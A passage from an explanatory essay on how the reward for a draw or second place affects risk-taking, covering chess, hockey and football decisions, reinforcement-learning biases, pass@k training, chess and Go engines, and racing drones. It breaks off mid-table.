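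Armageddon can be unfair to White. *Fairer Chess* (Brams and Ismail, 2021) reports that 35% of tournament games between non-elite players are draws and that White wins 55% of the rest. Among elite players, 58% are draws and White wins 64% of the rest. If players didn't change their style, White would win about 36% of non-elite Armageddon games and only 27% of elite ones. Organisers usually give White more time to compensate. The fair amount depends on how often the players would draw and how well White can force complications, so no single time advantage suits everyone.

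Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, proposes a narrower change. Under the normal rules, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and players sometimes repeat moves deliberately to get one. Qi would count such a repetition as a loss for White if White caused it, but would still let Black draw this way. In Qi's simulations, penalising both players increases White's advantage, because Black relies more on repetition to save difficult positions.

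Qi puts the draw rate at up to about 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the best chess programs. When one such program played against itself, the new rule reduced draws. White also sometimes won more often, apparently because avoiding repetition led to more complicated positions. Nobody has yet tested the rule in human tournaments, where players could still agree to a draw or trade down to a position that neither can win.

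Draw rates need careful interpretation because they can depend on what a tournament rewards. In Qi's sample of games from March 2026, players rated 2700 or above drew less often than usual, which Qi links partly to the Candidates Tournament. Only the winner of that event earns a match for the world title, so a draw can be worth much less to a player than the half point it scores.

### When to remove the goalkeeper

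Teams also choose how much risk to take under a fixed scoring rule. In ice hockey, a team may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker at any time. In *Pulling the Goalie* (2018), Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown calculated the best time for a losing team to do this.

They estimated that, in ten seconds of normal play, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring. Without its goalkeeper, a team's chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%. Removing the goalkeeper therefore worsens the team's average goal difference. But a team that is one goal down gets nothing for a narrow defeat, so conceding again may make very little difference.

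The table below applies these estimates to a team that is one goal down with five minutes left. It covers only which team scores the next goal, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Goalkeeper leaves with | Losing team equalises | Opponent scores again | No more goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| 1 minute left | 21% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 minutes left | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 minutes left | 26% | 48% | 27% |
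| 5 minutes left | 27% | 59% | 14% |

Removing the goalkeeper for all five minutes makes the opponent's next goal more than three times as likely, but it gives the losing team its best chance of equalising.

To find the best moment, let f be the team's chance of equalising later if neither side scores in the next ten seconds. Removing the goalkeeper adds 1.32 percentage points to its chance of scoring in those ten seconds and 3.65 to its chance of conceding. An equaliser raises its chance from f to 1, and another goal against it lowers the chance from f to 0. The change therefore pays when

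1.32 × (1 − f) > 3.65 × f,

which means when f is below about 27%. With these scoring rates, that happens with about 4 minutes 50 seconds left. Asness and Brown's fuller calculation allows for a comeback from two goals down, so a second goal against the team is less costly. It puts the best moment at 6 minutes 10 seconds, or 13 minutes for a team that is already two goals down.

Skinner's method for underdogs, which compares the expected lead with its spread, also supports removing the goalkeeper. With one minute left, doing so worsens the expected final margin from −1 to −1.14 goals but raises its standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.61. The average result is then 1.9 standard deviations below a tie instead of 3.6. A bell curve describes one minute of hockey badly, so the ten-second calculation is a better guide to when to remove the goalkeeper.

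Hockey coaches traditionally waited until about the last minute to pull the goalie. Asness and Brown suggest that coaches have more to fear from a heavy loss after an unusual decision than from a narrow loss after a normal one. A narrow loss earns the team no points, but it may still protect the coach's reputation.

### Caution on fourth down

American football is an even clearer example of excessive caution. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks, either for three points or to push the opponent further back. It can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ends.

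The economist David Romer estimated the value of each choice in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), using National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000. He looked only at the first quarter, when scoring more points on average is almost the same as improving the chance of winning.

A football team two yards from the goal line can kick for an almost certain three points or try for a touchdown, worth seven, with about a three-in-seven chance of success. Both choices average about three points, but trying for the touchdown is better because a failed attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, a much worse position than it would have after either kind of score.

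In Romer's sample, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and they almost always kicked when kicking was better. He estimated that better decisions would raise a typical team's chance of winning by about two percentage points per game, or roughly one extra win every three seasons. Teams so rarely went for it on fourth down that Romer had to estimate their chances of success mostly from third-down plays, where defences may behave a little differently. That adds uncertainty to close decisions, but it's unlikely to explain a pattern this one-sided.

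A coach's rewards can differ from the team's reward for winning. If the coach chooses to kick and the team loses, people may blame the players, but a failed gamble is plainly the coach's decision. Like a fund manager who fears dismissal, the coach may accept a lower chance of winning to avoid a failure that could get them fired.

People who feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain may play safe even when the points favour risk. Csató and Winkelmann cite research which found that football teams still cared more about avoiding defeat than about winning under the three-point rule.

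Some of the caution was probably also a mistake. Coaches couldn't easily calculate these values during a game, and they had few past attempts to learn from. A coach who remembers one disastrous failure may avoid the option for years and never learn how often it would have worked, just as the simple learning algorithm abandons a risky lever after a run of bad luck.

Coaches have since taken more risks. NFL teams now go for it on fourth down much more often than in Romer's sample, especially since the late 2010s, and NHL coaches remove the goalkeeper earlier, though usually well after the moment Asness and Brown recommend. Many teams now employ analysts who can make these calculations, which suggests that coaches were cautious partly out of ignorance. But the calculations also give coaches a public defence when a gamble fails, so we can't tell from the change how much of the old caution came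 from mistakes and how much from fear of blame.

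## What the learning algorithm does with a win-only reward

A learning algorithm distinguishes between results only by their reward. If a draw and a loss earn the same reward, training treats them as equal, whereas a coach who gets no points for a draw still knows that the team didn't lose.

### The gradient of the win probability

Policy-gradient methods adjust the numbers inside a neural network, its parameters, in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. With a win-only reward, the expected reward is the probability of winning, and its gradient is

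∇P(win) = E[R × ∇log π(game)].

Here R is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and π(game) is the probability that the policy gave to the moves it played. The term ∇log π(game) is the direction that makes those moves more likely. Since R is 0 after every other result, this equals

∇P(win) = P(win) × E[∇log π(game), given a win].

Only won games appear in this formula. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a batch of games and replaces R with R − c, where c is a baseline such as the average reward in the batch. *GameSmith* explains that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the moves in the game being scored, and that a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

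Suppose the chess program from the opening example plays 100 games with the level endgame and 100 with the unsound attack, and the results match their probabilities exactly. The average reward is 0.125 under win-only scoring and 0.375 in tournament points. Each game then pushes its moves up or down by these amounts:

| Result | Win-only reward | Tournament points |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.875 | +0.625 |
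| Draw | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Loss | −0.125 | −0.375 |

Under win-only scoring, a draw and a loss produce the same push, which makes the moves that led to them less likely. Over the whole batch, the endgame receives a total of −7.5 and the attack +7.5. In tournament points the totals are +12.5 and −12.5, so the same 200 games train the program toward the endgame instead of the attack. Some methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, but a draw and a loss still have the same effect.

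A network that learns to predict the reward estimates the chance of winning, so it too should give a dead-drawn position and a hopeless one the same value of 0. If the program can no longer win, every move has an expected reward of 0 and the updates average out to zero. The program therefore gets no training in how to save a draw from a bad position, except where the same moves also preserve some chance of winning.

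### When there is little to learn from

If every game in a batch earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every push is zero. This happens often when wins are rare. An agent that wins 1% of its games will win none of 32 games about 72% of the time. Yu (2025) makes this point in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* about language models rewarded only for correct answers. If no sampled answer is correct, the estimated gradient is zero, however much a success would be worth.

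Giving draws and losses the same reward makes the shortage worse. Eight games of the level endgame have a 66% chance of all earning the same reward under win-only scoring, compared with 43% under tournament points. Tournament points give a loss less than a draw, so a single loss among the draws is enough to produce an update.

*GameSmith* measured how often this kind of problem arises when language models learn by self-play. On three hand-written games (noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a trading game), draws rose for all four models tested, from 7–13% of games in the first 20 of 200 training steps to 25–31% in the last 20. When the models trained on a much larger collection of games, draws stayed between 3% and 15%. Every game had the same result in 4–13% of the groups of repeated games, counting only the runs that recorded this.

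Those models received different rewards for a win, a draw and a loss. A win-only reward would have treated a draw the same as a loss. If two equal players draw 30% of their games, all five games in a group earn the same reward about 1% of the time under the three-valued reward and about 12% of the time under a win-only one.

A more elaborate baseline doesn't solve this. *GameSmith* uses one that mixes the current group's results with a prediction based on other games, so even a group of identical draws produces nonzero updates. But the paper notes that these updates may carry no information. If every available move leads to a draw, they only add noise that averages to zero.

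Scarce wins also make the learner depend on whichever winning method it finds first. Yu considers a policy with two ways to succeed, one of which it almost never tries. If the policy tries that method once in 1,000 attempts and each update uses eight attempts, each update has less than a 1% chance of including it. Meanwhile, every success with the familiar method makes that method more likely. A program that got its first wins from wild attacks could therefore keep attacking even if patient play would eventually win more often, and one that first won through patient play could likewise get stuck on that.

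### A bias against noisy actions

Given two levers with the same average reward, Haupt and Narayanan's ε-greedy learner comes to avoid the riskier one, because early bad luck stops it from trying that lever again. This is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

To prove the result, Haupt and Narayanan follow the running total of the risky lever's payoffs. The learner pulls that lever in almost every round while the total is above zero, but only when it explores while the total is below zero. If it explores in 10% of rounds and then picks either lever at random, it pulls the risky one in 95% of rounds when the total is above zero and 5% when it is below. A stretch of 20 risky pulls therefore lasts about 21 rounds above zero and about 400 below. As the learner explores less and less, the stretches below zero take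 up nearly all of its time.

The first correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose the lever. A payoff of 1 then counts as about 1.03 when the lever is in favour and about 4.5 when it is out of favour. The rarer pulls move the total further, by just enough that it varies equally fast above and below zero, and the learner uses both levers equally often in the long run. Dividing by the probability itself would give an unbiased estimate of the average payoff, but it overcorrects, and the learner becomes risk-seeking in simulations. The square-root version works only with plenty of exploration, and it stopped working in a simulation with a third lever.

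The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate of any action the learner has seldom tried. The bonus is ρ√(log t / N), where t is the number of rounds played, N is the number of times the learner has chosen the action and ρ sets the strength. With ρ at 2, an action tried 10 times in 1,000 rounds gets a bonus of about 1.7, and one tried 500 times gets about 0.24. The learner therefore returns to actions that did badly at first. The correction works for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough.

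Under win-only scoring, the uncorrected bias can't discourage reckless play, because it responds to variance in the reward, and that variance depends only on the chance of winning. Suppose a solid plan wins 20% of its games and draws the rest, while a wild one wins 20% and loses the rest. Both give the learner a reward of 1 in 20% of games and 0 in the others, so the data give it no reason to avoid the wild plan.

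A win-only reward also removes the learner's bias against risk where it would otherwise have the most effect, which is between plans that average the same tournament points. A plan that always draws and a plan that wins half its games and loses half have equal averages, so this bias would move an ε-greedy learner towards the draws. With a win-only reward, the first plan averages 0 and the second 0.5, and the learner settles on the riskier plan.

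Bad luck can still make the learner slow to adopt a gamble that the reward favours. About a third of the time, the unsound attack fails on all of its first five tries. With enough exploration, though, the learner tries it again and finds that it earns the most reward on average.

### A bias towards noisy actions

Another common method, Q-learning, has a bias in the opposite direction. It estimates the expected reward for each move in each position, and it values a move using the highest estimate in the position that follows. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to belong to a move that has been lucky so far, so the value tends to be too high.

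For example, suppose a move leads to a position with five possible attacks, each with a true win rate of 20%. The learner has tried each attack five times and uses the observed win rates as its estimates. The highest of the five estimates averages 41%, about twice the true value. The learner would therefore usually rate this position above a quiet one that it knows from long experience to win 30% of the time. After 100 tries of each attack, the average highest estimate falls to about 25%, and the quiet position looks better.

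This bias favours actions with noisy *rewards*, which are not necessarily the actions with the most varied results. Five solid plans that each win 20% of the time and draw the rest would be overrated as much as the five attacks. Plans that rarely win have less noisy rewards. If each of the five plans won only 5% of the time, the highest observed rate would average 0.17, which is 0.12 above the true rate, compared with an excess of 0.21 for the attacks. The bias can therefore strengthen a win-only reward's push toward attacks when the safe plan hardly ever wins.

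Whether an error of this kind lasts depends on how the learner gets its data. A learner that is still playing tries an overrated attack more often, and the extra results bring the estimate down. It rarely tries an underrated attack, so that estimate stays too low. This is why ε-greedy can end up cautious even though it too picks the highest estimate. A learner working from a fixed set of old games can't make the extra tries, so its overestimates can persist. Double Q-learning, a standard remedy, uses one set of estimates to pick the best-looking action and another to value it, so that a lucky streak in the first set doesn't inflate the value.

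### Rewarding the best of several attempts

The methods so far score each attempt separately. Some recent training methods for language models instead count a task as solved if any of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this measure, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Making several attempts suits problems where a program can check the answers, such as coding exercises with tests. With eight independent attempts, a 20% chance of success on each gives an 83% chance that at least one succeeds.

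This sounds like an invitation to gamble, but for a single task with a right-or-wrong reward it adds nothing to the incentive that a win-only reward already creates. As *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, pass@k then depends on the policy only through p, and whatever raises p also raises pass@k. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give the gradient for one task as k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the ordinary one. The direction is the same, and only the size changes:

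| Success per attempt | pass@8 | Size of update relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Less than 0.000001 |

Training for pass@8 concentrates on tasks that the model rarely solves and almost ignores those it solves half the time. This can preserve variety, because once a method works fairly often, training stops making the model more likely to use it. Yu still considers pass@k a poor training objective, since it provides no signal when every attempt fails and very little once the model is reliable.

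Varying the method can help a model that gets more than one attempt and can't distinguish which method a task needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. With one attempt, it should always use A, which solves 60%. With two attempts, if it chooses independently each time, it does best by choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. It then solves 76% of problems within two attempts, but only 52% on the first.

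Language model training can produce a similar trade-off. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 model on competition mathematics problems. Compared with training for a single attempt, training for the best of eight lowered the success rate with one attempt from 22.2% to 20.7% but raised it with 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%. In their method, a wrong answer still earns some credit because it belongs to sets of k attempts in which another answer was right. If k is 4 and one answer in a batch of eight is correct, that answer gets a weight of 0.50 and each wrong one gets 0.21. If four are correct, each wrong answer gets 0.49, almost as much as a correct one.

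Barakat and colleagues found the same pattern in five training runs of a small mathematics model. Training for the best of eight attempts raised pass@8 by 1.65 percentage points and lowered single-attempt success by 2.40. They attribute this to interference between tasks, which all share the same network, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. In a separate test on a larger model, 29 problems that it rarely solved outweighed 627 that it nearly always solved, and the pass@k update pointed away from improving single-attempt success.

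Training for pass@k doesn't always cause this loss. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found that it kept a model's answers more varied and improved pass@k without lowering the single-attempt score. Barakat and colleagues' account would lead us to expect this result when learning hard tasks doesn't make the model worse at easy ones. Walder and Karkhanis also report gains on both measures when they reduced k during training.

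Ordinary training carries the opposite risk, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, calls "sharpening". The model uses its best method more often and stops trying the long shots that occasionally work. It then succeeds more often on a single attempt, but its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, may fall. Training can instead encourage variety directly. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained this way kept solving more tasks as it got more attempts, up to about 80, while agents trained by other methods levelled off at around 20 attempts.

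### When best-of-k raises the risk of each attempt

A best-of-k objective can encourage a program to take more risk as well as to try different methods. One way it can encourage risk is through interference between tasks. Suppose that a program must learn a single habit, safe or aggressive, for two equally common kinds of position. When it is ahead, safe play wins 90% of the time and aggressive play 60%. When it is behind, safe play wins 5% and aggressive play 20%. Safe play wins more often overall, by 47.5% to 40%. But if the program gets eight tries at each position and needs only one win, safe play succeeds in 67% of positions and aggressive play in 92%. The program therefore learns to play aggressively even when it is ahead, because either habit will almost certainly win one of eight tries there, and aggression helps when it is behind.

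A reward with more than two possible values can have this effect even on a single task. In the next table, the chess program earns tournament points, including half a point for a draw, but only the best of its k games counts.

| Games, of which the best counts | Level endgame | Unsound attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

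With three or more games, the attack scores higher, even though a draw keeps its full value and each attack still loses 70% of the time. After one draw, neither another draw nor a loss changes the score. Walder and Karkhanis show this effect in a simple simulated task where the reward rises as the agent gets closer to an edge and drops to zero beyond it. With more attempts, the agent should aim closer to the edge, and more of its attempts go over.

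Whether this is reckless depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A programmer can run eight candidate programs through a set of tests and delete the seven that fail, but nobody can undo a racing drone's crash. Barakat and colleagues add that many users of language models can make only one attempt, or have no reliable way to check which attempt is right.

Other learners favour risk because of how they update their estimates. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) uses a setting, β, that weights good and bad surprises differently. With β at 1, a result one point better than expected moves the estimate by 1.46 times the usual amount, and a result one point worse moves it by 0.54 times. For rewards that follow a bell curve, the estimate settles at the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a positive β makes the learner seek risk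 and a negative β makes it avoid risk.

*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, which sorts the rewards from k attempts and lets the designer choose how much weight each rank gets. Putting all the weight on the top rank gives best-of-k training, while putting weight on the lowest ranks makes the agent guard against bad results.

With a win-only reward, however, even the most cautious of these weightings doesn't make the program play for a draw. If only the worst of four games counts, the expected reward is the chance of winning all four, or p⁴, where p is the chance of winning one game. The program still chooses the unsound attack, which scores 0.0016, over the level endgame, which scores 0.000006.

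## What trained game players and racing drones do

### A chess engine with an adjustable draw value

Leela Chess Zero, the engine with an adjustable draw score, provides the closest thing to a direct test of how the value of a draw affects a trained player. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that AlphaZero and early versions of Leela predicted only the expected score, counting a draw as half a win. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

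In one sample output, the engine gives a position a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. The position is therefore worth 0.557 tournament points, or 0.395 under win-only scoring, and the engine can calculate both from the same prediction.

The LCZero project describes two drawn games that its chess program, Leela, played in a computer championship. In one, rival program Stockfish rated the position exactly level from move 22, while Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50. In the other, Leela predicted an almost certain draw from early on. Level positions like these are worth about half a point each in a tournament. Under win-only scoring, the first is worth more than 0.25 points and the second almost nothing.

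Lc0's developers added the draw score in March 2020, but they report that it worked less well than they had hoped, because turning it on had little effect on which openings Leela chose. They don't explain why, but perhaps the opening with the best expected score usually also wins most often. For example, if one opening wins 25% of games and draws 60%, and another wins 22% and draws 62%, the first has the higher expected score at every draw value from 0 to 1.

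Another possibility is that the draw score changes how the search values positions but not which moves the network proposes first. A network that learned under ordinary scoring may rarely propose the risky moves that a low draw value would favour. The Lc0 project mentions this limitation for a later setting called contempt, and advises users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions.

The developers also did a training run, T71.5, that used only Armageddon games. This changes the reward during learning, so it should be more informative than a setting adjusted after training. But only White has a win-only reward in Armageddon, because a draw counts as a win for Black. According to Lc0, Leela's Armageddon results suffered because White has too little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position.

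In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had AlphaZero play itself under ordinary chess rules and nine variants. Draws were more common in every version when the program had a minute per move instead of a second. With the extra time, White's average score in ordinary chess fell from 51.8% to 50.8%, so its wins exceeded its losses by only 1.6% of all games. When both sides defend better, a player who gives up a draw to try for a win succeeds less often. A win-only reward still favours that gamble, but the agent gains less from it and has fewer wins to learn from.

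### Contempt for a weaker opponent

Leela can also play for a win without any change in the value of a draw. In 2023 the developers added contempt, a feature that adjusts the engine's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss based on the difference between the two players' Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength). The invented figures below show how this can change which plan it chooses.

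| Plan | Win / draw / loss against an equal | Expected points | Win / draw / loss against a weaker player | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-level endgame | 2% / 96% / 2% | 0.50 | 5% / 94% / 1% | 0.52 |
| Tense middlegame | 28% / 40% / 32% | 0.48 | 45% / 37% / 18% | 0.64 |

Under tournament scoring, the endgame is better against an equal player and the middlegame is better against the weaker one. An agent rewarded only for wins would choose the middlegame against both, even though it scores fewer points that way against the equal player. Contempt increases risk-taking only where the opponent's mistakes are likely to make up for the risk.

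That depends on judging the opponent correctly. The Lc0 project warns that strengthening the contempt adjustment makes Leela gradually more aggressive, to the point of "overplay". If the opponent doesn't make the mistakes the engine is set to play for, the engine will lose games it could have drawn.

Contempt is also useful in handicap games. When Leela starts without a knight, the developers suggest a contempt of 250 rating points, which corresponds to the stronger player normally scoring about 81%. In their tests, Leela still played reasonably when starting without both a rook and a knight. An engine that far behind could rate almost every move as equally lost if it didn't allow for the opponent's mistakes.

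### AlphaZero takes the draw

AlphaZero has no such setting, and it sometimes accepts a draw that a strong human player would refuse. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed grandmasters positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves. In one, AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn and forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move," pointing out that Black could have played on with no risk of losing, while White would have had to defend accurately to draw.

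Schut and colleagues explain that AlphaZero learned to maximise the expected result and chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself. If several moves lead to a draw with correct play, this approach does not favour the one that is hardest to answer.

Playing on would have been better even with a draw worth half a point. If White made a losing mistake in one game in ten and Black never lost, Black would average 0.55 points instead of 0.50. Scoring a draw as 0 would not necessarily help, because if the search assumes perfect defence, every move has the same zero chance of winning. AlphaZero needed a better forecast of its opponent's mistakes, which contempt is meant to provide.

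AlphaZero doesn't always choose the move that looks safer. In another position, it kept the queens on the board when the grandmaster would have worried about an attack on the king. AlphaZero had calculated a tactical answer to the attack, so the move was less risky than it looked. In a third position, the grandmaster chose a bishop sacrifice that leads to a draw with correct play, while AlphaZero kept its advantage with a quiet pawn move. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often AlphaZero plays this way, but they do show how hard it is to judge an agent's willingness to take risks from how its moves look.

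### Winning at Go or winning by more

Rewarding a Go program for its margin of victory should stop it from giving up points when ahead. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) adds that it should also help in handicap games, where programs trained on wins do badly. But the paper warns that a margin reward can make a small chance of a huge win outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

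The invented choices below show how the two rewards differ.

| Position | Move | Possible results | Average margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Solid | 90% win by 0.5, 10% lose by 0.5 | +0.4 | 90% |
| Ahead | Greedy | 40% win by 30.5, 60% lose by 10.5 | +5.9 | 40% |
| Behind | Solid | Always lose by 3.5 | −3.5 | 0% |
| Behind | Wild | 20% win by 1.5, 80% lose by 20.5 | −16.1 | 20% |

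A program trained on wins chooses the solid move when ahead and the greedy one when behind, following the threshold model. A program trained on the margin does the opposite. Its reward ignores spread, so it accepts a wide range of results whenever the average is higher.

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) derives this pattern for games that involve chance, showing that a program playing to win chooses moves with a higher variance in the final score when it is losing.

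Go involves no chance, and a perfect player who always maximised the final margin would also win every winnable game. But real programs can't calculate to the end and have to estimate how an unclear position will turn out. Pasqualini and colleagues argue that the error in those estimates acts like chance, so a more uncertain position behaves like one with more variable scores. They tested the idea in AlphaZero-like software with the help of a human expert.

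The 9×9 program trained on the margin, which kept overreaching in level positions, was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than its counterpart trained on wins. At that gap, it would win fewer than one game in 5,000 between them. The estimate comes from 207 matches of 20 games each. The program also stopped improving early in training, so how it handled risk may account for only part of the difference.

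Go has no draws when the scoring includes a half-point, so these results don't show what happens when a draw earns nothing. They do give a mechanism for why programs trained on wins play safely when ahead, and they predict that the same programs will play wildly when behind.

### Drones that race to win

Most racing drones learn from a reward for steady progress towards the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) instead trained two simulated drones against each other, with a reward mainly for being in front. The researchers then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training.

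| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate first | +10 |
| Passing a gate second | +5 |
| Completing a lap first | +50 |
| Crashing out of the race | −2 |
| Touching something without crashing out | −0.1 per time step |
| Turning sharply | A small penalty that grows with the rate of turn |

A drone in second place still earns half the reward at every gate, so this isn't a pure win-only reward. Each track has six gate passes per lap. Before the smaller penalties, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 and one that follows throughout earns 30, or about 27% as much.

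A drone that crashes out gets a small penalty and also loses everything it could have earned later. Suppose a drone is second with one lap left and can try a dangerous overtaking move. If the move works, the drone leads all the way and earns 110. If it fails, the drone crashes and gets −2. Trying the move raises the drone's expected reward if it works more than about 29% of the time. If second place earned nothing, that threshold would fall to about 2%, and also removing the crash penalty would lower it to zero. So most of the deterrent comes from the reward for second place.

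Pasumarti and colleagues compared their policy with three others in simulated three-lap races, 50 for each pairing. Two of the others learned alone, one from the progress reward and one from the race reward. The third learned against a rival from rewards for progress and overtaking. Their policy won 91% of its races on average, across two tracks with and without obstacles. On the simpler track without obstacles, it won all 50 races against the solo progress policy, but only 62% against the solo race-reward policy and 66% against the policy rewarded for progress and overtaking.

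A "draw" in these races means that both drones crashed, which is the worst result for the drones' owners. The safe outcome is finishing second. A low draw rate is therefore a good sign in drone racing, whereas in chess it may mean that a program is avoiding safe results.

The collision data don't show that rewarding progress is inherently safer. The figures below come from drones that trained and flew alone, with 50 three-lap runs on each track.

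| Track | Progress reward: collisions | Runs completed | Race reward: collisions | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Simple, with obstacles | 175 | 0% | 12 | 98% |
| Complex | 1 | 98% | 16 | 94% |
| Complex, with obstacles | 0 | 0% | 69 | 0% |

On the complex track without obstacles, the race reward led to more collisions than the progress reward, but the drone trained on it was also slower, taking 6.42 seconds a lap against 5.68. It seems to have flown less well, not to have accepted crashes in exchange for speed. On the simple track with obstacles, the progress reward did much worse, because a drone loses reward whenever it moves away from the next gate to get around an obstacle.

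With real drones on the simple track, the policy trained to race had lower collision and failure rates than the solo progress policy, but it crashed in all three of its races against the drone rewarded for progress and overtaking. Two crashes happened when it had a clear lead, and the other happened at the start, when both drones were rushing for the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to the rival's erratic flying, which was unlike anything their policy had met in training. Any caution the policy had learned for protecting a lead didn't carry over to this opponent.

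The drone's speed changed with the state of the race. The researchers compared how it flew on the complex track when racing a competitive copy of itself and after that copy had crashed.

| Speed | Rival racing | Rival crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 9.9 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| Average speed | 5.9 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Speed at the final gate | 8.3 m/s | 5.4 m/s |

Pasumarti and colleagues call the slower flying risk-averse, since a drone with no rival left collects every first-place reward as long as it keeps going. Their interpretation fits the threshold model. The drone may also have slowed down because sharp turns are penalized, so gentler flying loses less reward even where there is no danger of a crash. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but the drone clearly hadn't learned to fly at its limit in every situation.

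The race also rewards behaviour that makes the other drone more likely to crash. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. Once the rival is out, the leader receives a reward of 10 for every remaining gate, and it is not penalised for the rival's crash.

### Agents with a set taste for risk

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, changed how much risk agents take without changing the reward. Like Delétang and colleagues, they gave different weights to results that were better than expected and results that were worse. The weights depend on a setting, τ, which runs from 0 to 1, and they are equal at 0.5. At 0.1, a result worse than expected counts nine times as much as one that is better than expected by the same amount, and at 0.9 the reverse is true.

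They first tried this on a small grid where the agent must reach a flag without stepping into water, while a wind often blows it off course. Agents with τ at 0.8 or 0.9 took the shortest route, right beside the water. Those between 0.2 and 0.4 went the long way round. The agent at 0.1 was so cautious that it didn't always reach the flag. Rewards can also make agents too cautious. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames* found that loss-averse rewards led to passive play.

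Nine agents, one for each τ from 0.1 to 0.9, then played each other at two games. In SumoAnts, two simulated four-legged robots try to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. The cautious robots spread their legs and stayed low, while the bold ones kept attacking. Agents with τ below 0.5 beat those above it, and performance improved steadily as τ fell.

SumoAnts gives a reward of 2,000 for a win, −2,000 for a loss and −1,000 for a draw, so if a loss is worth 0 and a win 1, a draw is worth only 0.25. Leaving aside some smaller rewards that help the robots learn, this should encourage equal opponents to gamble. Yet the cautious agents did better, probably because a robot that attacks gives up its stable stance and is easier to topple. Attacking lowers a robot's expected reward if it wins fewer than a quarter of the games that would otherwise have been draws and loses the rest.

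The second game, Slimevolley, is a simple form of volleyball in which each player starts with five lives. No risk level beat all the others. The agent at 0.4 beat the one at 0.2 in 97% of games, but the agent at 0.6 was about even with both. Jiang and colleagues think the agent at 0.2 got stuck on a strategy with a weakness that the agent at 0.4 happened to exploit. With only one trained agent at each risk level, an odd result like this can look like an effect of risk preference.

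They also trained groups of five agents in which a weak agent copied a stronger one, including its τ, and then changed the value slightly. In these groups, τ settled between 0.2 and 0.4 in SumoAnts and between 0.3 and 0.7 in Slimevolley. The best agent from such a group beat the boldest agent with a fixed τ, set at 0.9, in 97% of SumoAnts games and 96% of Slimevolley games. Extreme boldness therefore did badly in both games, although moderate boldness was no handicap in Slimevolley.

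### Changing only the draw value

None of these studies trains otherwise identical agents with different draw values and compares the risks they take. Leela's draw score is applied after training, and its Armageddon run gave the two sides opposite rewards for a draw. The drone study never removes the reward for second place while keeping everything else the same.

In ordinary chess, a game is drawn by stalemate if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Tomašev and colleagues retrained AlphaZero under a rule that made forcing stalemate a win and left all other draws unchanged. With a minute per move, White scored 51.1%, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 games of each. With a second per move and 10,000 games of each, the scores were 53.0% and 51.8%. The new rule may have helped White slightly, but White's average score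 doesn't show whether either side took more risk.

Jiang and colleagues unintentionally came close to running a better test. For comparison with their own method, they trained a group of five Slimevolley agents with different rewards, multiplying the bonus for winning a life by a number β and dividing the penalty for losing one by β. Play in which nobody lost a life still scored 0. On a scale where losing a life is worth 0 and winning one is worth 1, that safe result is worth 1/(β² + 1).

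| β | Bonus for winning a life | Penalty for losing a life | Value of neither |
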